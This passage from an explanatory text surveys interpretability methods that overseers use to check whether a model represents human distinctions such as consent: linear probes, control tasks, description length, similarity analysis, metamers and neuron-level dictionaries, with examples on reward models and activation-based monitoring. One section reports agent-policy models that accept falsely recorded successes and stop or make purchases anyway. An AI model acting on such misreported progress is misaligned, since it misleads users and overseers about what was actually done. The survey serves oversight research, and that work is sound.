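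Nobody can compute the teaching risk of a large language model, because its activations depend on the prompt in a highly nonlinear way and there is no agreed list of features for human values, let alone weights for them. The formula is still a reasonable guide to which distinctions to look for. A missing distinction does more harm if a lot of reward depends on it, and less if something the model already perceives can stand in for it. Rough weights may be enough to set priorities, because the risk depends on their squares. In the five-cell world, the outermost cells have twice the weight of their neighbours but account for four times as much of the squared risk. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, an overseer should check whether the model can recognize signs of an overdose long before checking whether it can tell British spelling from American, even if spelling is much easier to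 test.

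## Probing: reading a distinction out of the activations

The most direct way to find out whether a model represents a distinction is to train a probe on its activations. Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads email threads and answers requests for employees' phone numbers. Its overseers want to train it to give out a number only if the employee has consented. Before training, they want to know whether the model's activations already separate threads with consent from threads without it.

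### Building a probe

The overseers first have to define the distinction. An employee called Maria might agree to share her phone number and then change her mind, or agree to share only her work number. Her manager might agree on her behalf. A probe learns whatever rule fits its labels, so if the labels count the manager's agreement as Maria's, a good score will not show that the model can tell the two apart.

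Next they collect examples, perhaps 1,000 threads with consent and 1,000 without, and label each one. They run the model on every thread and record its activations without changing its parameters. Each token has its own activations at every layer, so a thread of 500 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 16,000 lists of numbers. Researchers usually pick a few positions, such as the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The last token of Maria's reply would be another sensible choice.

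The overseers then fit a classifier, most often a linear probe. If h₁, …, h_d are the activations at the chosen layer and token, the probe's estimate of the probability of consent is

p = σ(w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b),

where the logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training picks the weights w and the constant b that give the correct labels the highest probabilities, often with a penalty on large weights.

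Finally, they test the probe on threads it has not seen. The simplest score is accuracy. Another common one is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random thread with consent higher than a random thread without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The overseers must keep the test threads separate from the training threads, so all variants of one conversation should go into the same set. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's attempts at hard mathematics problems, using at least four attempts per problem. When they split the attempts at random, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with a training attempt. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, but in the smaller of their two models one effect they were studying came out at 0.085 instead of 0.037. The overseers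 also have to choose the layer without looking at the test results, because the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

If 90% of the threads contain consent, a probe that always predicts "yes" is 90% accurate. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the share of the most common label easily reveals this problem, but memorization and misleading cues are harder to detect.

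Much early probing work asked whether activations reveal a word's part of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could simply learn that "walk" goes with the label "verb", without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorize them. Then

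selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) repeated this test on ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their probe, a small neural network, identified the part of speech with 97.5% accuracy at the first layer that takes context into account. It also learned the random labels with 91.9% accuracy, so its selectivity was only 5.6 points. At the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe did better on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to start with a linear probe.

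For the phone assistant, the overseers could randomly mark each employee as "agrees" or "refuses" and apply that label to every thread about the employee's number. Suppose a probe predicts these random labels with 85% accuracy on new threads about the same people. Then 88% accuracy on real consent would be weak evidence that the model represents consent, since some people agree more often than others and the probe may just recognize them.

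Selectivity is an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in a real sentence but has only one label in a control task, so the best solution is to memorize a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe. A model that represents each word very clearly makes the random labels easier to memorize, which could lower its selectivity.

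Control tasks also don't show whether a probe relies on a cue that correlates with the label. People who refuse often write "sorry", so a probe that detects this word will do well on most threads but fail on "Sorry for the late reply, of course you can." One way to check for this is to train a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the words of the thread but none of the model's activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence that the model represents anything beyond such cues.

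Subhnil and colleagues used such a baseline for mathematics. Their probe predicted whether the model's final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both a four-billion-parameter and an eight-billion-parameter model. The baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided in advance to credit the activations only if the probe beat the baseline by at least 0.05, so the probe failed their test. It would have passed against a weaker baseline, a simpler classifier using the same eleven features, which reached only 0.75 and 0.74.

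Another remedy is to test the probe in a domain that was absent from its training data. The overseers could train it on threads about phone numbers and test it on threads about photographs or medical records. A probe that relies on the vocabulary of phone numbers should do worse there. A drop is not proof of a surface cue, though, since the model might represent consent differently in each domain. (Matched pairs of threads that differ only in consent can remove many cues at once.)

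### Counting the effort

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard the distinction was to learn. Probes on two layers might both reach 95% accuracy, one after 50 examples and the other after 50,000. This difference matters to someone planning to fine-tune on a limited number of examples. Voita and Titov therefore measure description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

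Suppose a sender knows which threads contain consent and a receiver has only the activations. With two possible labels and no probe, sending each label takes one bit. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending the label takes −log₂ p bits, the same loss as in the definition of usable information. But the receiver doesn't start with the probe, and sending its weights would take bits too.

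The online code avoids this cost by having both sides train the same probe as they go. The sender divides the examples into S blocks and sends the labels of the first block at full price. Both sides train a probe on that block and use it to encode the second. They then retrain on both blocks to encode the third, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1.

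Here t₁ is the number of examples in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The activations and labels of block i + 1 are xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁, and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i.

Suppose the overseers have 800 threads and compare two layers. Each invented figure below is the number of threads in a block times the average code length per label.

| Threads | Probe trained on | Middle layer (bits) | Early layer (bits) |
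|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 threads | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 threads | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 threads | 400 × 0.2 = 80 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 |
| Total | | 290 | 410 |

Sending every label without compression would take 800 bits. The probes on both layers end up equally good, but the one on the middle layer needs fewer examples to get there, so its code is shorter. Description length therefore directly measures extractability, while usable information depends only on the best probe in the family, however many examples it takes to find it.

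In the ELMo experiment, the part-of-speech labels took 96 kilobits to encode and the random labels took 515, although the accuracies were only 5.6 points apart. At the layer without context, where the random labels had the higher accuracy, they still took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the part-of-speech labels. Voita and Titov obtained similar results with a second code that directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. They also found that code lengths were stable across ten probe designs, while accuracies were not.

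Description length penalizes memorization, but a probe that relies on the word "sorry" would still have a short code because the word is very easy to learn. The overseers would still need a text-only baseline or a test in a new domain.

### What reward models represent

Researchers have already used probes to study distinctions close to human values. Many developers fine-tune chatbots with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to score any response. The score is usually a weighted sum of the final activations h at the last token, r = ⟨w, h⟩. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains linear probes on these activations without changing them. Its benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An easy version has two labels for each quality and a hard version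 has three.

The reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, while a baseline built from the same Llama model averaged 75.2% and 62.0%. The gap on the easy version was larger for harmlessness, where the reward model scored 90.9% and the baseline 80.4%. No reward model did well on all six qualities, and GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B reached only 51.5% for three levels of correctness.

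Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. In the complexity task, 12,016 of the 13,875 training responses are labeled "basic", so a probe that always predicted "basic" would be right about 87% of the time on similar data. Five reward models, with two to eight billion parameters, all scored 90.9%, which would make sense if their probes predicted the same label nearly every time. A word counter might do well on verbosity, so a text-only baseline would be especially useful there.

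A quality that a probe can read may have no effect on the reward. Suppose h has two entries, one for harmlessness and one for verbosity, and w = (0, 1). A probe could read harmlessness perfectly from the first entry, but the reward would depend only on verbosity.

Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each to fine-tune the same language model by reinforcement learning. For every quality, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the fine-tuned model's answers beat the original model's. The reward models differed mainly in their starting model and amount of training data, so more data may have improved both probe accuracy and win rate without one causing the other.

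They also tried using the activations during fine-tuning. They grouped labelled responses into clusters for each quality and skipped any training sample whose activations were far from all the clusters. The fine-tuned model's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas skipping the same number of samples at random lowered it to 54.3%. Distance from the clusters seems to indicate that the reward is unreliable, though not which quality the reward model overlooked.

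### Agents that overlook a failed step

Probes can also reveal information that a model represents but doesn't act on. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies small, fast models that choose an agent's next move, such as whether to stop or continue. Each model receives the goal, the agent's record of its own actions and a text description of the current state. In one case, the goal was to turn on Wi-Fi, and the record listed this as done, but the screen showed the switch still off. The model gave stopping a probability of 0.65. When the record falsely listed failed steps as successes, the models stopped, moved on or made a purchase in 53% to 100% of cases.

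The researchers built 6,175 states by varying the record and the observation separately. The states covered real Android screens, the text-based household simulator ALFWorld, and the simulated online shop WebShop. A linear probe then used the activations at the position where the model gives its answer to predict whether the last step had worked. The researchers tested it on apps, household tasks or shopping goals that were absent from training. The table gives AUROCs for three open models with four to twelve billion parameters.

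| Domain | Model's own score | Linear probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone screens | 0.63–0.69 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.55–0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores are the least informative, because a failed step in ALFWorld or WebShop leaves an obvious trace in the text, such as the message "Nothing happens." The text-only classifier could find that trace just as well. The perfect scores do show that the models often ignored plain evidence. In the phone tasks, the failure is only implicit in a long description of the screen, and the probe clearly beat both the text-only classifier and the model's own score.

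Recorded success tends to go with real success, so a probe might have learned from the record instead of the screen. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore also tested the probes on only the states recorded as successful. On phones, the probes still reached 0.74 to 0.79, while the models' own scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.61. Extracting the distinction also took little training data, since a probe trained on just ten phone episodes did better than the model's own score.

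The probes did not carry over well to new kinds of data. One trained on artificial phone screens reached only 0.63 on real ones. The researchers also used a probe as a safety check that could block purchases in WebShop. When they trained it on their constructed states, it blocked 95% of purchases, and the agent's success rate dropped from 8.5% to 2.5%. Training it on a few hundred states from the agent's own runs raised the success rate to 13.5%. If the phone assistant's overseers test consent only on threads they wrote themselves, they may learn little about how the assistant performs on real email.

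### What a failed probe shows

If the consent probe does no better than chance, that shows only that this probe, with these examples and positions, did not find a usable trace of consent. The activations may still contain one, because different prompts almost never produce identical activations.

A low probe score may result from how the researchers trained the probe. On the hard version of MRMBench, two reward models with seven billion parameters scored just 17.9% for coherence. Always answering "coherent" would be right about 68% of the time on the training data. The researchers trained the probes on 9,829 examples in a single pass, in batches of 128, which allows only 77 updates to the probes' weights. A score so far below a constant guess probably reflects the fitting or the mix of labels more than what the reward models represent.

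A probe may also read the wrong layer or token. In the 32-layer phone models, the outcome of a step became readable around layer 16, and the best probes were 55% to 75% of the way through the network. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) compared token positions in the language model Qwen2.5-3B by probing for how often each letter occurs in a word. Accuracy was above 90% at individual tokens in the early layers, but below 80% at the prompt's last token, where the model begins its answer. A probe for consent could succeed at the end of Maria's reply and fail at the end of the thread.

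#### Pooling and too little data

Researchers often pool activations, meaning that they average them over many positions before fitting a probe. This can hide details, as a counting task for the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B illustrates. The model receives two pictures of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and has to state how many there are of each colour. It gets every count right for only 3% of objects. Its vision encoder produces separate activations for each patch of a picture. A linear probe on the average over patches, trained on about 80 objects, recovers all the counts for 1.5% of objects. This low score doesn't show that the encoder loses the counts, because the averaging could have removed them.

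With 900 training objects, a probe on the same averages reaches 21%. A probe that learns which patches to focus on reaches 61.7% with 800 objects, and one that estimates counts at every patch and adds them up reaches 77%. The first conclusion was therefore wrong, because of both the averaging and the shortage of data. The patch-focusing probe's accuracy rises from 14.7% with 200 objects to 42% with 400 and is still rising at 800, so its best score is not a limit on what the activations contain. The better design also depends on the model, since focusing on patches works better than adding up estimates for another model, Gemma4-31B.

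#### Distinctions that a linear probe cannot read

A distinction may also depend on a combination of activations, as with the bank assistant's rule that the person asking must match the account. A small neural network can then succeed where a linear probe fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) calls the difference between the two accuracies the probe gap. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a problem when it reasoned at length. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and the nonlinear one 0.76. But a more flexible probe is not always a safer choice. When the task was to predict the model's success rate as a number, long reasoning lowered the nonlinear probe's performance more than the linear probe's.

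Even a nonlinear probe may miss something that affects behaviour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite, without any examples in the prompt. In five of the 72 combinations tested (12 tasks in each of six models), the vector produced the correct answer in 46% to 90% of cases, even though three methods, including a small neural network, failed to read the answer from the activations.

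Subhnil and colleagues conclude that a representation can affect behaviour even when a tested probe can't decode it. The probe, a neural network, read activations from prompts without examples, and the model may not have worked out the answer until the added vector indicated the task. Failing to find the answer in the activations therefore doesn't rule out that the model represents what it needs to produce one.

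#### Bad labels

Subhnil and colleagues also report a negative result with care. They wanted to find the step at which a failed solution became unrecoverable. To label it, they stopped the model's reasoning at different points, sampled new continuations, and looked for the point after which at most 10% succeeded. They then trained a probe to find that step in the four-billion-parameter model. The probe came within two steps in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the solution's length, and it did not beat that rule in any of ten runs.

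The researchers still say that the activations may contain the step. Each label rested on only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so many labels may be wrong. For about half the solutions, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. Averaging the outputs of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups, which suggests that the probes picked up a little more than length.

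Their other results show that a probe's scores can depend heavily on its training. They compared solutions that had become unrecoverable partway through with wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued. In the larger model, a probe trained on whether the final answer was right gave the unrecoverable solution the higher score in 76% of random pairs. A probe trained mainly on the success rates of continuations did so in only 40%, though both probes used the same layers. The probes differed in more than their labels, so the labels may not fully explain the gap.

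### Making a negative result convincing

A negative result is more convincing if the same method succeeds where the distinction is known to be present. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examines whether converting a model to use weights with only three possible values removed knowledge or only prevented the model from expressing it. The researchers first checked their linear probe on artificial activations. It scored 100% when they had planted the answer and about chance when they had not.

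They then trained the probe on 8,000 four-option exam questions and tested it on 14,042 others. It scored 43.76% on the original model and 26.19% on the converted one, where chance is 25%. Since the probe worked on the original model, a lack of examples or badly chosen questions can't easily explain its failure on the converted one. However, the planted signal was linear, and the probe read only the final layer. The knowledge might survive in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

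Adding a nonlinear probe addresses part of this doubt. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe for contradictions had an error rate of 86.1% in the late layers, and that a small neural network did little better, at 83.4%. The paper lists other possible explanations for these high error rates. Unrelated activations may mask the signal, or the signal may be spread thinly over many activations. The earlier layers' better scores may also have come from signs of the model's upcoming answer, rather than from knowledge of contradictions that the late layers then lost.

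For the phone assistant, the overseers could add the sentence "Maria has consented" to some threads and "Maria has not consented" to others, and check that the probe can tell them apart. They could also run the probe on a stronger model that handles consent well. If it passes both tests, they should try it on the assistant at many layers, both at the end of Maria's reply and at the end of the thread, and try a nonlinear version too. They should also check that adding more training threads no longer improves the score, and that two people labelling the threads independently mostly agree.

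If the probe still fails after all this, the overseers have good reason to think that consent is hard to extract from the model's activations. Before they try to improve how the model represents consent, they should check whether a careful human reader could tell from the threads who has consented. If not, the assistant needs a record of who has agreed to what.

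## Comparing the model's representations with human distinctions

A probe can only test a distinction that someone has thought of. The phone assistant's overseers looked for consent because they knew it mattered, but they might never think to check whether the model separates a work number from a home number. Researchers look for distinctions that nobody has listed by comparing how people and models group the same situations, searching for inputs that only the model treats as alike, or trying to list everything a network encodes.

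### Similarity analysis

Similarity analysis relies on the fact that people can often tell how alike two situations are without being able to explain why. An overseer picks a set of situations and asks people to rate the similarity of every pair. The overseer then runs the model on each situation, records the activations at one layer, and computes how similar they are for every pair. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Finally, the overseer correlates the human ratings with the model's similarities. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rankings, because the two sets of numbers are on different scales.

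Suppose the overseers compare four things the phone assistant could do:

- A: give a colleague Maria's number after she agreed
- B: give a colleague Maria's number after she refused
- C: give a colleague the front desk's number
- D: read Maria's medical file out of curiosity

In this invented example, the activations are A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (0.6, 0.8), C = (1, 0) and D = (−0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of A and B is their dot product, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

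| Pair | Human rating (0–100) | Human rank | Cosine similarity | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 80 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| B and D | 70 | 2 | 0.28 | 4 |
| A and B | 30 | 3 | 0.96 | 1 |
| B and C | 25 | 4 | 0.60 | 3 |
| A and D | 10 | 5 | 0.00 | 5 |
| C and D | 5 | 6 | −0.60 | 6 |

The ranks differ by 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. With six pairs, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 10 / (6 × 35), or about 0.71. Despite this fairly high correlation, the model represents A and B as the most similar pair, while people consider them quite different. People also group B with D, presumably because both violate Maria's privacy, while the model represents them as different. Both mismatches point to consent, which the overseers didn't have to name in advance. They would have missed it if they had looked only at the overall correlation.

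The model may still represent the distinction despite the mismatch. Subtracting the first activation from the second gives −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B, so a linear probe could separate them. Cosine similarity weights every activation equally, so a small but important difference can be obscured by what the two situations have in common. The overseers can use the result to decide what to probe for next.

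The method also needs many ratings, since fifty situations form 1,225 pairs and a thousand form almost half a million. If none of the chosen situations involves a home number, the ratings can't show whether the model can recognize one. Rane and colleagues also warn that similar geometry does not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

### Do human-like representations help with learning values?

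A learner tends to extend a lesson to whatever it represents as similar, so if its representations differ from people's, it could draw the wrong conclusions from correct feedback. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is penalized for stealing candy. The robot should then also avoid other actions its owner considers harmful, without having to try them first.

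Their theory describes a learner entirely by the similarities between actions. Suppose the learner has tried two actions and received rewards y₁ and y₂. The two actions have similarity p to each other, and each has similarity c to a new action. If every action has similarity 1 to itself, the learner predicts that the reward for the new action will be

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p).

If both rewards were −1, p is 0.5 and c is 0.75, the learner predicts that the new action will also earn −1. A learner whose representation makes c only 0.15 predicts −0.2 from the same two penalties. The prediction error grows in proportion to the error in c. According to the theory, a mistake about how the new action relates to past lessons does more harm than an equal mistake about how the lessons relate to each other.

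To test this on human judgements, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper." They had 200 people rate how similar the actions were and another 200 rate them on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty. They also measured similarity in 20 language models. For 16 of these they compared embeddings of the descriptions, and they asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate each pair. The correlation with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.063 to 0.396, and GPT-4 had the highest.

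The researchers then used each model's similarities as the fixed representation of a simple learner. At each of 1,000 steps, the learner chose from ten actions and received a reward close to people's average rating of its choice. The researchers trained it on 25 of the 50 actions, then stopped the learning and tested it on the other 25.

Models with more human-like similarities chose more moral actions. The correlation between human-likeness and average morality was 0.36 during practice and 0.63 on the new actions. The second figure rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured human-likeness only on pairs that combined a practised action with a new one, which fits the theory. An overseer who can collect only a few ratings should therefore use them on pairs that match a planned lesson with a situation where it should apply.

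For eight of the other qualities, the correlation on new actions was between 0.23 and 0.61. The exception was difficulty, for which human-like similarities brought no significant benefit. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because how difficult an action is depends too much on the individual. The results for safety during practice were also mixed. With morality as the reward, the more human-like learners took slightly more actions rated below 50, but these were mostly borderline cases, and seriously bad actions became rarer.

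A control experiment shows that human similarities are not better for every reward. When the reward was the number of characters in the description, a learner with similarities based on length averaged 80 points during practice, while one with human similarities averaged 70. When the reward was morality, the length-based learner averaged 44 and the one with human similarities averaged 80.

The 20 models differed in many ways besides human-likeness, so the correlations don't show that human-likeness caused the better performance. Gradually blending each model's similarities with the human ones improved performance for every model, which is more direct evidence. But blending gives the learner human judgements, and a developer would still have to get a network to learn them. When nine chat models chose actions themselves in a text version of the task, human-likeness correlated only 0.1 with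 reward. Most of them averaged less than one immoral action per run, so there was little room for improvement.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave. They then measured how each round of training changed the model's choices between conflicting values, across a set of 66 values. Before training, they had represented each value by, for example, the average difference between the model's activations for responses that support the value and responses that oppose it.

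The similarity of two such representations correlated at 0.45 with how much training on one value moved the model toward the other. The highest possible correlation for any symmetric measure was about 0.89. Similarity between written descriptions of the values correlated at only 0.05. Training on one value may therefore have little effect on another with a similar description, and overseers should compare a model's activations on examples of behaviour before they rely on the names of values.

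### Images that a model places too close together

An overseer can search for pairs that a model represents almost identically and show people only those, instead of collecting ratings for every pair. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Eyes Wide Shut?* for CLIP, a vision encoder trained to match images to captions and used in many vision-language models. They searched two large image collections and kept the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

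The researchers then worked out from the pairs what CLIP seemed to have missed and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. Of the vision-language models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that.

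The mistakes fell into nine patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger CLIP models with more training data did clearly better on only two of them, colour and the state of an object. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP to process images, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. When the researchers added DINOv2's activations to an earlier version of LLaVA, the share of pairs it got right rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. The same change raised LLaVA-1.5's score only from 24.7% to 28.0%.

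Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder*, dispute Tong and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP overlooks important details. They used pairs of pictures that differ only in a spatial relation, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate, and tested whether models could match each picture to its caption. CLIP matched both pictures correctly in 1.9% of left-right pairs, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually chose the same caption for both. LLaVA-1.5 matched 93.2% of the pairs using the same CLIP encoder with unchanged weights, so the encoder must have preserved the distinction.

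CLIP produces one summary of the whole image as well as separate activations for 576 patches. Tong and colleagues had compared only the summaries, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patches. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with a method that needs less compute, it matched 68.9% of left-right pairs with the patches but only 8.7% with the summary alone. They also turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces one list of activations per image, and it matched 95.1% of the pairs when the prompt included the question but none when it did not. A model's activations for two images can therefore be nearly identical unless the prompt includes a question about the difference, so overseers should record activations with the task in the prompt.

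On a reworked version of the questions from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, CLIP scored 14% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 36%. LLaMA-3-V, which combines the same encoder with a newer language model, scored 50%. Much of the original failure was therefore in extracting details from the encoder's output, though the scores don't show how many of the remaining errors come from the encoder itself. The search for image pairs depends on the second encoder, since a detail that neither CLIP nor DINOv2 represents will never produce a pair to inspect.

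### Inputs made to match

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, construct collisions rather than searching existing images, which can only find collisions already in the collection. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it until the model's activations at a chosen layer closely match those for a natural image or sound. The resulting input, called a model metamer, differs physically from the original but produces nearly the same activations from that layer on. If the model ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognize what the metamer depicts.

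People mostly did not recognize the metamers. In experiments with about 20 people each, participants sorted images into 16 categories. For ten vision models with standard training, recognition fell as the researchers matched deeper layers, and it was close to chance at the deepest. Many of these metamers looked like noise to people, yet the models classified them the same way as the originals. Results were similar for two speech-recognition models, for vision models trained without labels, and for models trained on altered images that made them rely more on shape than on texture.

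In adversarial training, developers train a model on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. People recognized the resulting metamers more often, but still less often than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained models, however, those more resistant to such changes did not have significantly more recognizable metamers.

A metamer is stronger evidence of a lost distinction than two similar summaries are, because later layers cannot recover a difference that an earlier layer has removed. Metamers also show that a good overall match does not guarantee that a model keeps the distinctions people make. Three of the vision models ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, but people could not recognize the metamers generated from their deep layers.

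The main drawback for an overseer is that the model will probably never encounter a patch of noise in real use. Such a patch proves that the model ignores something people rely on, but not that it would confuse any two real situations. A search guided by human responses, as in the newer method *MAME*, might get closer to the differences people care about. The idea is harder to apply to language models because a program can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a token with an entirely different one.

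### Listing what a network encodes

The most ambitious approach is to list everything a network encodes, so that an overseer could search the list for "consent" or "home number". Anthropic (2023) explained that many researchers had given up on using neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, as the entries because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

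The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers tried to separate them with sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

The entries d₁ to dₙ, called features, are the same for every input, while nearly all the amounts a₁ to aₙ are zero for any one input. People or other models label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. A tidy dictionary can be misleading, because the usual summary scores often don't show whether its features reflect anything the network learned in training or just patterns already in the data.

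#### The return to neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of interpretable neurons to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data.

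In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons in language models and what those neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, so a list of neurons is much more useful than the cat-and-car example suggests.

The list may still be very long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts one language model had selected for each token, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models of up to 35 billion parameters needed, allowing the same rise in loss. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but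 the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

#### Turning activations into text

Other tools translate activations directly into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how activations in a middle layer affect the model's later output, and uses that estimate to read out the concepts the activations represent. When the phone assistant processes Maria's reply, an overseer could check whether words like "refused" appear in the lens's output.

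In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely, which proved difficult, to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Tools that turn activations into text have been more practical than complete explanations, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but the team considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar shift a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

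#### Why a missing entry proves little

The model may represent consent even if the word appears nowhere in such a list, because the label may be incomplete. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John, so an overseer who searched the descriptions for "John" would miss the neuron. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for Colorado that occasionally contributes to "tornado", and a label based on the neuron's most common use would omit "tornado".

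The tool may also be too weak. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the J-lens by fitting it separately to different groups of activations and filtering out noisy ones. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which were present in the activations even when the older lens missed them.

A distinction can also be too rare to affect the scores researchers use to judge a list. Suppose that leaving consent out of the description of a model raises the prediction loss by 5 bits on one token in 10,000. The average loss rises by only 0.0005 bits, which nobody would notice, even if those few tokens determine whether the assistant gives out a phone number.

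Finally, a distinction may be spread over many entries, none of which represents it well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers, so a classifier trained on labelled examples can often extract more than the best entries on a list. Finding "consent" on a list would give the overseers a good starting point, but if it is missing, they still need to train a probe.

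### Do capable models share human concepts?

Comparing a model with people is most useful if both draw roughly the same distinctions. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this will be true of very capable AI.

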